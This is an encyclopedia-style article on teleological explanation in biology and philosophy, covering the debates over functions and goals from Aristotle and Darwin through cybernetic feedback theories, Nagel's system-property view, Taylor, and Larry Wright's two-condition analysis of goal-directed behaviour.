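# Teleological explanation and Larry Wright's account of goal-directed behaviour

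## What it means to explain something by its end

To give a teleological explanation is to explain why something exists or happens by citing an end or result that it serves. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, meaning "end" or "goal". For example, hearts beat in order to pump blood, and a rabbit that has seen a fox runs in order to escape. Biologists, doctors and everyone else routinely explain things this way. Philosophers have often been suspicious of the practice, because the pumping and the escape come after the things they are supposed to explain. In the 1970s the American philosopher Larry Wright argued that such explanations are ordinary causal explanations with a special form, in which something exists or happens because of what it tends to bring about. The debate around that proposal began with theories of feedback in the 1940s and now extends to animals that learn and to machine-learning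 systems.

### Functions and goals

Pumping blood is the function of the heart, while escape is the goal of the rabbit's running. A function is what a part, a trait or an artefact is for, not just what it does. Hearts also make a throbbing sound, but few people would say that they are for throbbing. Goals belong to behaviour, which is goal-directed when it occurs for the sake of some result. Windscreen wipers still have their function on a dry day, but escape is no longer the rabbit's goal once the fox has gone and the rabbit is eating again.

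A single rabbit shows how loosely the two fit together. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, borrows an example from two other biologists, Bock and von Wahlert. The legs of a rabbit have the function of locomotion, but the animal may use that faculty to get away from a predator, to reach food or a better habitat, or to look for a mate. The function of the legs is the same on each occasion and the goal of the running is different. (Bock and von Wahlert called these uses "biological roles", and Mayr avoided the word "function" when he meant a role of this kind, which is a fair sample of how unsettled the vocabulary is.)

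Some philosophers start from the goal of a whole system and derive the functions of its parts. The usual example is a thermostat. Tugby, in *Teleology*, counts it as arguably goal-directed and on that basis assigns its bimetallic strip the function of gauging temperature. He is also willing to consider houseplants and even the water cycle. Mayr would have stopped well before the water cycle, because on his view processes such as a river flowing to the ocean or hot iron cooling have an end point but no goal.

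In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, the biologist Ayala (1970) sorted biological examples into three categories. The first is conscious purpose, which perhaps includes a deer's flight from a mountain lion. The second is self-regulation, such as the control of body temperature, and a thermostat is a man-made example. The third is structures suited to a task, such as the hand, which is for grasping but regulates nothing. Ayala allowed that these categories overlap, since an eye is for seeing but also adjusts itself to brightness and distance.

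### Three ways to ask why there is a heart

Someone who asks "why?" about a heart may want to know how it works, which is explained by its chambers, valves and contracting muscle. They may want to know how it came to be there, which is explained by the growth of the embryo and the ancestry of the species. Or they may want to know what it is good for, which is getting oxygen and nutrients to the tissues. A person can know one of these answers but not another. William Harvey, the seventeenth-century physician who worked out the circulation of the blood, could say what the heart did without having any idea how animals had come to have hearts.

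To explain something teleologically is to claim that it came to be there at least partly because of what it is good for. This is a stronger claim than saying that it is useful. Ayala gives the example of gills, which let fish exchange oxygen and carbon dioxide with the water. A teleological explanation adds that fish have gills *because* gills do this. Many useful effects don't meet this condition. Birds and people eat corn, and people enjoy looking at peacocks, but these facts don't explain why wild corn has seeds or why peacocks have their plumage.

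Restating a teleological explanation in other terms can easily lose the "because". According to Ayala, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel proposed that a statement about the function of gills is a compressed argument: fish respire in water that contains oxygen; without gills they could not; therefore they have gills. Ayala agreed that teleological and causal accounts are compatible, but he thought this restatement drops the implication that respiration is the reason why gills exist. He seems to be right, since Nagel's argument gives good grounds for believing that fish have gills but doesn't explain how they came to have them.

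### The standing worries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists five common objections to teleological notions. Four come from a list that Mayr published in 1988: that these notions require causes to come after their effects, assume a mind at work where there is none, posit a special life-force, and are incompatible with explanation by mechanism. The fifth, taken from Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, is that they cannot be tested. Mayr himself did not think that these objections refute teleology, and he answers most of them in his 1992 essay.

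Most theories of function and goal are designed to answer the objection about time. Garson illustrates this objection with the kidney in *Function and Teleology*. A kidney must be part of the animal before it can filter blood, so how could the filtering explain why the kidney is there? The rabbit raises a further difficulty, because if the fox catches it, the escape that supposedly explains its running never happens.

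We can explain deliberate human action by its end without supposing that the future affects the past. A woman who exercises for the sake of her health acts on a thought about health that she has before she exercises. Applying this solution to a kidney raises the objection that explanation by ends requires a mind, because a kidney has no thoughts and no engineer planned it. Thomas Aquinas argued that things without intelligence move towards ends only because some intelligent being directs them, as an archer directs an arrow, and he took this as a proof of God. One can also accept that ends require a mind but conclude that organs do not really have functions and that biologists speak *as if* someone had designed them.

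Malfunction makes the absence of a designer an even bigger problem. A camera malfunctions when it fails to do what its manufacturer made it to do. A diseased kidney also fails to do what it is "supposed" to do, but it has no manufacturer, and Garson asks what could take the manufacturer's place.

The vitalists' answer was that something over and above physics and chemistry accounts for the directedness of life. The embryologist Hans Driesch called it an "entelechy", and the philosopher Henri Bergson called it an *élan vital*. Mayr conceded that the charge of bad metaphysics was fair against the vitalists and against much eighteenth- and nineteenth-century writing, but he denied that it applies to a Darwinian who uses teleological language.

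Mayr answered the problem of time with the idea of a program. When a turtle swims to the shore to lay her eggs, he argued, the goal does not lie in the future, because information in her genes or nervous system already specifies it. The program is material and exists before she starts swimming, so the cause comes before the behaviour. But Garson points out that Mayr defines a program as information that leads a process towards an end, so the definition relies on the notion it is supposed to explain. Mayr also admitted that biologists infer the program from the behaviour. Unless someone can identify the program independently, saying that an animal pursues a goal because it has a program for doing so explains rather little.

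A different reply appeals to natural selection. Hearts exist now because hearts in past animals pumped blood, which helped those animals survive and reproduce. The effects that explain today's hearts are therefore effects of earlier hearts, so the causes still come before what they explain. Several later theories of function build on this idea.

The supposed conflict with mechanism depends largely on the other complaints. The encyclopedia presents it as a consequence of backward causation and life-forces, so an account that uses neither should avoid it. A complete physical description of how a kidney filters blood also doesn't compete with an account of why animals have kidneys, because how an organ works and why animals have it are different questions.

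Biologists test claims about function against evidence. Gazelles, for example, sometimes leap stiffly into the air when a predator is near, a habit called stotting. In 1986 the zoologist T. M. Caro tested the predictions of rival hypotheses about its function and concluded that one of them, related to detecting predators, remained the strongest. How testable a claim about function is depends a good deal on whether it concerns present usefulness or past selection. Biologists can study present usefulness through observation and experiment, but past selection is harder to establish, and Ron Amundson and George Lauder have argued that it generally cannot be established for extinct animals.

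### Ends from Plato to Darwin

Plato, in the *Timaeus*, described the living world as the work of a divine craftsman who modelled it on the eternal Forms. In this account, a creature's ends come from a mind outside it. Aristotle placed ends within the organism. An embryo has its own principle of change, and the adult form it develops towards is its own end. Some readers take Aristotle to have believed in a separate kind of causation by ends. Garson prefers a more generous reading, in which the Greek *aitia* means "reason" as much as "cause", and Aristotle was saying what a good explanation of an animal's parts has to mention.

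In 1790, Immanuel Kant held that people cannot help understanding organisms as purposive, and that mechanical explanation cannot fully account for things that grow and reproduce. But he denied that science could establish a purpose as a cause in nature. He considered the idea of purpose "regulative", meaning that it guides the search for hypotheses but is not part of their content.

Charles Darwin's theory of 1859 explained adaptation without a designer, but scholars still dispute whether it also did away with ends. T. H. Huxley thought it had dealt a "deathblow" to teleology as commonly understood. The botanist Asa Gray instead praised Darwin for bringing teleology back to natural science, and Darwin replied that the remark pleased him. Mayr maintains that Darwin gave teleology up soon after he adopted natural selection, while Ayala maintains that he replaced a theological teleology with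 a scientific one. Mayr and Ayala disagree less than these claims suggest, since both hold that selection has no foresight and that it accounts for hands and eyes. Ayala calls an explanation teleological if a trait's usefulness accounts for its presence, while Mayr finds the word misleading for anything that results from selection after the fact.

### The word "teleonomy"

By the middle of the twentieth century, some biologists wanted a word for end-directedness that carried none of this history. Colin Pittendrigh suggested "teleonomic" in 1958. Calling a system teleonomic meant recognising that it is directed at an end, without claiming that the end produces anything. The philosopher Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, thinks this rightly separates description from explanation. A naturalist can observe that a turtle's journey is directed at egg-laying before anyone has a theory of why turtles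 make such journeys, and the observation still holds if the theory fails.

Hennig also points out that the psychologist Floyd Allport had already used "teleonomic" in 1937, for descriptions of what a person is habitually trying to do. Hennig adds that Pittendrigh misread Aristotle when he blamed him for treating ends as productive causes, since Aristotle kept the two apart.

Biologists soon gave the new word "teleonomy" different meanings. George Williams used it for the study of adaptation, and Jacques Monod for the project, common to all living things, of preserving and multiplying their species. Mayr restricted "teleonomic" to processes controlled by a program, and so put an explanation back into a term that Pittendrigh had meant to be descriptive. These differing uses support Ayala's 1970 warning that a change of vocabulary would settle nothing, because someone would still have to define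 the replacement.

### Three tests for an account of function

Philosophers commonly judge an account of function by three tests. It should show how citing an item's function helps explain why the item is there. It should distinguish functions from lucky benefits, such as the nose's ability to hold up spectacles. And it should allow for malfunction, so that a kidney still has the function of filtering blood when glomerulonephritis, a swelling of its tiny filtering structures, prevents it from doing so properly.

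The first two can conflict. Garson describes a patient whose heartbeat sounds wrong to a doctor, who then finds a life-threatening fault and treats it. The sound has saved the patient's life, so it is part of the reason that heart is still there. An account that counts every such effect as a function must say that the heart is for making sounds, at least in this patient, though most people would call the sound a lucky benefit.

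The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the tests as canonical in the current debate, though neither universally accepted nor strict conditions of adequacy. Robert Cummins rejects two of them. In his view, a function helps explain what the containing system can do, not why the part is present. He also denies that an account must allow for malfunction. On his account, a heart with a hole in its septum that cannot circulate enough blood simply lacks that function. Paul Davies and Arno Wouters likewise doubt that malfunction has an important place in how biologists assign functions. Wouters suspects that the demand to account for it came from philosophers of mind, and Ema Sullivan-Bissett partly agrees. She grants that describing biological practice and giving a natural account of mind and language are separate projects, but she thinks malfunction is indispensable to at least the second.

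The tests were framed for functions, but we can set similar ones for goal-directed behaviour such as the rabbit's flight. An account of goals should show how citing the escape helps to explain the running. It should not count a patch of clover as the rabbit's goal just because the rabbit happens to end up there. It should also allow that the rabbit was running to escape even if the fox catches it.

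## Purpose defined by feedback and persistence, 1943 to 1977

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces a short paper they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to this work. Machines that corrected their own course suggested a way to define purpose without mentioning minds or life-forces. Over the next three decades, several philosophers tried to develop this idea into a definition that would apply to torpedoes, kidneys and cats.

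### The classification of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow counted any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour. They proposed to study behaviour by comparing what goes into the thing with what comes out, ignoring its internal structure. They called behaviour active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as when someone throws a stone. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event.

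Although people make clocks for a purpose, a clock does not behave purposefully on this definition, because its movement does not tend towards a final condition. A gun doesn't either, since someone can just as well fire it at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose built into how it works.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, and defends the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to their mouth, not which muscles to contract or in what order.

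The next division depends on whether signals from the goal guide the behaviour while it is under way. A frog sees a fly and strikes, but the strike is probably too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change it. The torpedo receives signals from the ship throughout its run. The authors reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour of the torpedo's kind, in which the difference between the present state and the final state controls what happens next. Engineers call this difference the error, and they call this kind of control negative feedback because the signal holds back movements that would otherwise go past the goal. (In positive feedback, as in some electrical amplifiers, the returning signal adds to the original one and corrects nothing.)

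### One loop of a homing torpedo

Suppose that a torpedo's sensor detects a ship 20 degrees to the right of the torpedo's heading, and that every second the feedback loop turns the torpedo through half of this error. After one second the error is 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. If the ship swerves and is suddenly 12 degrees to the left, the loop reduces the new error to 6 degrees and then 3, without any advance information about the swerve.

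If *e* is the error and the steering corrects a fraction *k* of it each second, the error one second later is (1 − *k*)*e*. The error shrinks whenever *k* is between 0 and 2, although above 1 the torpedo swings from one side of the target to the other as it approaches. If *k* is 2.2, an error of 20 degrees to the right becomes 24 to the left, then 28.8 to the right, then about 34.6 to the left, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this kind of failure undamped feedback. They compared it to a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When a patient with this damage lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

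A steadily moving target causes a different problem, a lasting error. If the ship's direction shifts by 4 degrees every second and *k* is 0.5, the error settles at 8 degrees, because each correction of 4 degrees only makes up for the ship's latest movement. A torpedo that allowed for the next 4 degrees would close the gap. Its behaviour would then be predictive, and the last division in the classification is between predictive and non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows what it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes prediction of a higher order, since the thrower has to foresee the stone's path as well as the target's.

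According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, teleology had been discredited mainly because people thought it required a cause that comes after its effect. Feedback requires no such cause, since each error comes before its correction. But they also declared purposefulness to be independent of causality altogether. They had therefore picked out a class of behaviour without claiming that the goal explains the behaviour.

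### Richard Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper in 1950, arguing that nobody can identify a purpose from movement. A man walking up and down a station platform may be waiting for a train or trying to keep warm, and his steps may be the same either way. An observer has to guess which, although, as Taylor remarked, people need not watch their own behaviour to find out what their purpose is.

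Two of the original authors, Rosenblueth and Wiener, replied in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper, and they stood by their approach. They also distinguished a machine's purpose from its maker's. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, mentions their example of a weapon that turns out, against its designer's intentions, to be organised so as to kill innocent people.

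The weapon example shows that a maker's intention does not settle what a machine's behaviour is directed at. It doesn't help with the man on the platform, whose steps fit two purposes equally well. A defender of the 1943 approach could suggest watching him for longer, to see whether he gets on the train when it comes or keeps walking after the sun comes out. This replaces the question of what he is doing now with that of what he does as conditions change. Later versions of the theory made the same substitution.

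### Plasticity and persistence

In 1945 the biologist E. S. Russell described the marks of goal-directed behaviour as continued activity towards a goal, the use of alternative means to the same end, and success in the face of difficulties. His description uses the words "goal" and "end", so it cannot define them. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 tried to describe such marks in purely causal terms.

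The two central notions, which some philosophers and biologists have recently revived, are plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it makes compensating changes that keep it on course when a disturbance would otherwise prevent the outcome, though it only has to do this for disturbances within some range. Tugby illustrates both with a falcon that makes its way to nearby prey from wherever it starts in a field. If the prey moves or something blocks the way, the falcon changes its flight.

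Braithwaite defined plasticity formally. An animal's internal state and the set of conditions around it, *f*, together determine a chain of events, which may end in a given outcome, Γ. For an animal in a particular state, Braithwaite called the collection of all the *f*s that lead to Γ the "variancy", and he counted behaviour as plastic if the variancy has more than one member. The falcon's variancy with respect to catching a vole includes many positions of the vole and many arrangements of hedges, but excludes any field where the vole is already down its hole.

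Sommerhoff's definitions concern what would have happened in other circumstances. Roughly, a response is adapted to its circumstances if, in different circumstances, it would have differed in a way that still led to the same outcome. He wanted an account that applied equally to people, organisms without intentions and machines.

Nagel called this family of theories the "system-property" view because it makes goal-directedness a property that a system has through the current organisation of its parts, regardless of how that organisation arose. A guided missile assembled by accident could still be goal-directed. On this view, functions depend on goals. Shivering has the function of keeping a person warm because it contributes to the whole body's goal of staying at about 37°C.

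### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a round bowl is a problem for this view. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and still ends up there if someone flicks it on the way down. It is therefore plastic and persistent with respect to lying at the bottom, yet hardly anyone would call that its goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, because the same is true of a pendulum coming to rest and of many other things that settle into a steady state. Nagel accepted that without a further condition the term "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would be useless.

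Following Sommerhoff, he added the condition that the variables involved must be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that, within limits, either can have any value at a given moment whatever the value of the other. The marble fails this condition because the force pushing it back depends directly on how far it is from the bottom. For a small displacement *x* in a bowl of radius *R*, that force is about *mgx*/*R*, where *m* is the marble's mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the displacement doubles the force, and the laws of mechanics allow no other value.

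Nagel's example of a goal-directed system is the one that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If someone drinks a lot and the proportion rises to, say, 91 per cent, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release it more slowly until the proportion falls back. No law of physics or chemistry by itself ties a proportion of 91 per cent to a particular rate of work in the kidneys. Damaged kidneys may not speed up when the proportion rises, so the response depends on how a healthy body is organised.

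The philosopher Andrew Woodfield objected that the disturbance and the compensation are not independent in a working system, since the system's purpose is to make the compensation match the disturbance. In 1977 Nagel revised the condition to discount any balance that the system itself brings about. He illustrated this with the governor of a steam engine, whose arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up and reduce the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms.

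Bedau replied that the same is true of the marble, which no longer returns to the middle when pushed if the bowl is shattered. The governor and the bowl both restore a balance because of general laws together with a particular structure, so a test that takes the structure apart cannot distinguish them. He also argued that extra complexity doesn't help. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has two independent restoring forces, gravity and magnetism, but is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. In his view, the marble isn't goal-directed because its return to the bottom does no good to anyone or anything. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the physics would be the same, but we would readily say what the organ was for.

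Nagel had anticipated part of this difficulty in 1961. In a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012), he recalled that people before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, and stopped thinking so once they understood the physics better. He left open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

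### The cat at the empty mousehole

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further objections, which he took up again in a 1963 book. One is the problem of the missing goal object. A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole is waiting for a mouse, but there is no mouse to send signals that could guide her, or with which she could reach a "definite correlation". The same problem arises for an explorer looking for the fountain of youth.

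A thermostat suggests a partial answer. If it is set to 20°C but the boiler has broken down and the room is at 14°C, the thermostat keeps calling for heat because its reading is 6 degrees below its setting. It doesn't need a signal from a room that is already warm. A feedback theory can therefore allow for a goal that is never reached, provided that something inside the system fixes the target. But this abandons the original plan of defining purpose from outside, and it leaves open what in the cat corresponds to the thermostat's setting. Some later philosophers, including Adams in 1979, explored the idea that every goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. Tugby objects that it is hard to see how very simple systems could literally contain such a representation.

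Braithwaite's theory has trouble with the cat for a different reason. On his theory, we ascribe a goal on the evidence of earlier occasions when similar behaviour succeeded, which makes it difficult to account for goals that animals or people rarely or never reach. Dropping the requirement that behaviour reach its goal would avoid this problem, but it leads to Scheffler's other objection, the difficulty of multiple goals. The cat's crouching would then fit many possible outcomes. She would catch a mouse if one came out, but she would also drink cream if someone put a bowl of it nearby. The theory therefore needs grounds for saying that she is waiting for a mouse and not for cream.

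The cat's goal might depend on what she *would* do. If a mouse had come out, she would have chased it and kept after it when it dodged. This accounts for the empty hole, and Tugby thinks it is the best chance for a theory of this kind. But it can still miss a goal the cat has or attribute one she lacks. Suppose her owner would have offered her salmon just as a mouse appeared. She would then have ignored the mouse, although she really was waiting for one. She would also have gone after the bowl of cream, although she was not waiting for it.

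Adding "unless something gets in the way" does not repair the definition. Nobody can list everything that might get in the way, and if an obstacle is whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim becomes that she would catch it unless something stopped her, which is equally true of catching a bird. Tugby points out that philosophers had the same trouble when they tried to define properties such as fragility by what would happen if someone struck the object. Decades of failed repairs count against defining goal-directedness this way, though he doesn't claim to have proved that no such definition can work.

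A natural reply to the question about cream is that the cat is crouching at the mousehole because doing so is a way of catching mice and doesn't help her get cream. This seems right, but it concerns the reason for her behaviour, while plasticity and persistence concern only the outcomes the behaviour leads to, or would lead to, under various conditions.

### Functions under general laws

Nagel and the philosopher Carl Hempel also wanted functional explanations to fit a general model of scientific explanation. On this model, to explain something is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. According to the National Academies' *Ernest Nagel*, Nagel also recognised probabilistic, functional and historical explanations, but he thought the best examples of scientific explanation were deductive.

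Hempel's 1959 analysis shows how hard it is to fit functions into deductive explanations. Suppose we try to deduce that an animal has a heart from what hearts do. The animal is in good working order, which requires that its blood circulate. If it has a beating heart, its blood circulates. It does not follow that it has a beating heart, because something else, such as an artificial pump, might be circulating the blood. It follows only that the animal has something that keeps its blood moving, and this does not explain why it has a heart.

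The deduction would be valid if the last premise were that blood circulates *only* if there is a heart. Nagel's argument about gills includes a premise of this kind, that fish could not respire without them. He held that merely imaginable substitutes are irrelevant, since the premise is about actual fish. This reply is fair as far as the logic goes, but it makes the explanation depend on there being no substitute, which most people who say that fish have gills in order to respire are not claiming. It also does not answer Ayala's complaint that the argument leaves out the "because".

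Hempel saw another possibility in laws of self-regulation. If animals of a certain kind respond to a threatened need by changing until it is met, biologists can predict that it will be met. For example, when a surgeon removes one kidney, the other usually grows and takes over much of the missing kidney's work. Here the end result helps to predict what happens, and the explanation relies on the kind of persistence that the system-property view describes. But this kind of explanation applies only where such a mechanism exists, and it does not explain why the animal had kidneys in the first place.

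### Nagel's comparison of 1977

In his John Dewey Lectures at Columbia University in March 1977, Nagel compared three views of goal-directed behaviour. The intentional view is modelled on a person who acts to achieve a goal they have in mind. This avoids backward causation, but Nagel argued that it cannot cover machines, parts of organisms, or organisms without beliefs or intentions. Woodfield had tried to extend the view to any process that results from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that a tadpole turns into a frog, yet nothing in its genetic material much resembles a desire. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks the tadpole is a strong objection, but adds that Woodfield may still have been right that people are partly projecting human features when they speak of goals in biology.

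Mayr applied the program view to the egg-laying turtle. In *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis* (1974), he wrote that many biologists believe their statements lose something important when teleological language is removed. Nagel, according to *On Ernest Nagel on Teleology in Biology*, thought it acceptable to eliminate such terms. Mayr called a program "closed" if its instructions are fixed in the genes and "open" if learning can add to it, and he believed that most complex animal behaviour comes from open programs. He did not think feedback was essential. In his view, the program starts a process and feedback makes it more accurate.

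Nagel objected that having a program is not enough to make a process goal-directed. The knee jerk is a programmed response, but he did not count it as goal-directed. According to Suppes, his reason was that the reflex lacks persistence, which would persuade only someone who already accepted persistence as a test. Nagel also found the idea of an open program obscure and hard to apply. He argued that Mayr could not consistently exclude "automatic" processes, such as a stone falling, without also excluding clocks, which Mayr wanted to include. His main objection was that nobody observes the program when judging that a process is goal-directed, so the judgement must rest on something else. Okasha rejects this argument because it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people recognise one. People could recognise water, for example, long before anyone knew its chemical composition.

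Nagel defended the system-property view, with plasticity, persistence and independent variables as the conditions for goal-directedness. He accepted that, under the last condition, an engine with a governor would no longer count as goal-directed if the link between its speed and the governor's arms were itself a law of nature, even though it would run exactly as before.

Okasha notes that Nagel and Mayr both assumed they knew, apart from a few hard cases, which processes are goal-directed, and that they tested their theories against this supposed knowledge. They seem to have been too confident, since Mayr counted the workings of a clock as goal-directed, while Rosenblueth and colleagues had used the clock as an example of a machine without a purpose. The cat at the mousehole is a better test, because nobody in the debate doubted that she was waiting for a mouse. The intentional view can explain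 her waiting by what she wants, but it does not help explain the tadpole. Nagel's view covers the tadpole but has no convincing way to rule out cream as the cat's goal.

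## Taylor and Wright on goal-directed behaviour, 1964 to 1976

Nagel and Braithwaite had asked which outcomes a system would reach under various conditions. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), based on his Oxford doctoral thesis, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor asked instead why behaviour occurs. He answered that behaviour is teleological when it occurs because it is "required" for a goal. In 1972, Larry Wright kept this "because" and changed the rest of the formula.

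### Taylor's laws and Noble's objection

Taylor was arguing against behaviourist psychologists, who explained behaviour mechanistically as responses to stimuli. They wanted laws that connect a particular stimulus, such as the sight of a fox, with a particular movement. A teleological law, as Taylor understood it, instead states that a behaviour occurs whenever the animal and its surroundings are in a state in which that behaviour is required for the goal.

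Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, states Taylor's idea compactly. He calls an animal "A/G" if its situation and build are such that doing A soon would make it become G shortly afterwards. The animal has G as its goal if it reliably does whatever would lead to G, within the limits of its physical abilities. A predator whose goal is eating will kill or climb when doing so would get it a meal, so the generalisation covers movements that have nothing physical in common.

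Predictions based on laws of this kind can fail. Before seeing which way a rabbit goes, an observer can work out that it has to go left around a hedge to reach its burrow. Taylor thought it was an empirical question whether such laws or mechanistic ones are basic to behaviour, and he thought the evidence available in 1964 could not settle it.

Denis Noble objected in 1967 that a non-teleological law could always replace Taylor's. Whenever the rabbit has to go left, its brain and surroundings are in some physical state, and a law could link the movement to that state without mentioning the burrow. Noble (2022) recalls in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* that Taylor's position seemed to require that a difference in behaviour might have no corresponding difference at a lower level, which he found hard to accept as a physiologist.

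Taylor replied the same year that there need not be a gap. Suppose researchers match a series of behavioural states, B1, B2 and B3, with neural states E1, E2 and E3. Every B has its E, but the Es might look disordered while the Bs show a pattern that explains the behaviour. On its way to the burrow, for example, the rabbit jumps a ditch, goes around a hedge and squeezes under a gate. A list of the brain states behind these movements could be complete without showing that all three were ways of getting to the burrow.

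Noble answered that, in that case, the validity of teleological explanations is a conceptual question, not an empirical one. This is a good point against Taylor, who had hoped to settle the matter with evidence. If both descriptions fit every observation, no experiment can distinguish between them. But this does not show that teleological explanation is flawed, and Noble himself later moved much closer to Taylor. In his 2022 article he discusses the squid, which escapes predators by jet propulsion triggered by a giant nerve fibre. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed a mathematical model of the impulse in that nerve. Noble now holds that a model at this level cannot explain why the squid's behaviour is directed at escape, for the reason that came out of his exchange with Taylor.

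### Wright's two conditions

Wright began as a critic of attempts to translate teleological language into other terms. In *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism* (1968), he questioned the assumption that a teleological description is legitimate only if it is logically equivalent to one that mentions no goals. "The missile changed course in order to intercept its target" means more than that the missile changed course after the target did, or even because the target did. Similarly, someone could describe two Siamese fighting fish mating purely as the movement of coloured shapes. But if those movements never led to offspring, and some other movements did, they would not be mating. By this reasoning, Noble's substitute law could be true of every movement the rabbit makes and still not mean the same as Taylor's.

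In "Explanation and Teleology" (1972), Wright proposed an analysis of what the goal adds. He kept Taylor's idea that the behaviour occurs because of how it is related to the goal, but he no longer said that the goal must *require* the behaviour. That word causes trouble when there is more than one way to succeed. A rabbit with two burrows equally close does not have to run to either one in particular, yet it runs to one of them in order to escape. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, states the resulting analysis as two conditions. Behaviour B occurs for the sake of a goal G if and only if:

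1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Wright's 1972 paper analyses goals. He published his analysis of functions in 1973, and his book *Teleological Explanations* (1976) covers both. He used the term "consequence etiology" for a causal history (etiology) that satisfies the second condition, in which a thing's tendency to produce a result helps to explain why the thing occurs.

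The word "tends" allows for failure. Suppose a rabbit caught in the open escapes three times in ten if it runs, and once in ten if it sits still. Running usually fails, but it makes escape more likely, which seems to be enough for the first condition. (Koons's theory of causation requires a cause to make its effect certain or highly probable, which would be too strict for this case.) Running also tends to tire the rabbit and flatten the grass, so the second condition is needed to pick out which result is the goal.

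### The rabbit, the torpedo and the stone

One way to test the second condition is to change what the behaviour would lead to and see whether the behaviour changes too. If the rabbit is in a thicket that the fox cannot enter, running out would not help it escape, and it stays where it is. If someone removes the patch of clover in its path, it runs just as fast. This suggests that the rabbit runs because running tends to lead to escape, not because running tends to lead to clover.

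Wright's conditions also imply that the cat at the mousehole is waiting for a mouse, since crouching at mouseholes tends to catch mice and does not tend to bring cream. This works only if "crouching" refers to a kind of behaviour rather than this one instance, because the hole in front of her is empty and crouching at it today will not catch anything.

A homing torpedo turns right when the ship is to its right. The turn tends to bring the torpedo to the ship, and it occurs because it has this tendency, since the torpedo would have turned left if the ship had been on the left. A torpedo whose rudder has jammed to the right might also hit a ship by turning right, but it would have turned right wherever the ship was, so its turn fails the second condition.

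This dependence has a limit, however. If a mechanic crosses the wires between the sensor and the rudder, the torpedo steers away from the ship every time, and it keeps doing so even though these turns are useless. Its normal turns lead to the ship only because engineers wired it that way. A defender of Wright can reply that the engineers chose the wiring for what it does, so their choice is part of the causal history of each turn. But this reply doesn't work for Nagel's missile, which was assembled by accident.

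A stone rolling downhill satisfies the first condition, because rolling tends to bring it to the bottom. But it rolls because of its weight and the slope. If someone builds a wall halfway down, rolling no longer leads to the bottom, yet the stone still sets off. So Wright can exclude the stone without Nagel's requirement that the variables be independent.

Some other inanimate processes are harder to exclude. Koons describes a channel in which fast-flowing water prevents silt from settling. Settled silt would slow the water, so the water flows fast partly because its fast flow keeps the channel clear. Both conditions appear to hold, but hardly anyone would say that the water flows fast *in order to* keep the channel clear. The conditions therefore seem to need an addition or restriction.

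### Causes that come first

On Wright's analysis, the rabbit runs partly because running tends to lead to escape, not because its future escape causes it to run. This tendency exists before the rabbit moves and remains even if the fox catches it. Koons calls this "higher-order causation", because the causal link between running and escape is itself one of the causes of the running.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected that Wright had not explained how a fact about what something does now could cause anything now. She thought the second condition should refer to the past. On her version, the rabbit runs now because earlier runs tended to lead to escape. Wright had explicitly rejected this change. Koons defends Wright on the ground that the tendency is a timeless fact about how the world works, not a fact about the present case, and argues that such facts can be part of a causal explanation.

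Koons is right that the tendency is general, but Millikan's question still needs an answer. A general truth about rabbits and foxes can affect this rabbit's legs only through something in the rabbit. That might be an inherited reaction that spread because it saved earlier rabbits, or a habit learned from experience. In people it might be a thought. All of these exist before the behaviour, so none involves backward causation. Wright's formula, however, does not specify any of them. Lowell Nissen complained in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* (1983) that Wright had not removed the threat of reverse causation from the explanation of nonhuman behaviour. The complaint has some force against the formula alone, but much less once someone has identified how the tendency affects the animal.

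Wright wanted his analysis to be acceptable to empiricists, who hold that claims about the world must answer to observation. In 1972 he argued that teleological explanations require no new scientific method. Researchers can find out whether running improves a rabbit's chances, then change the situation so that running no longer helps and see whether the rabbit still runs. Arthur Minton discussed both philosophers in *Wright and Taylor: Empiricist Teleology* (1975).

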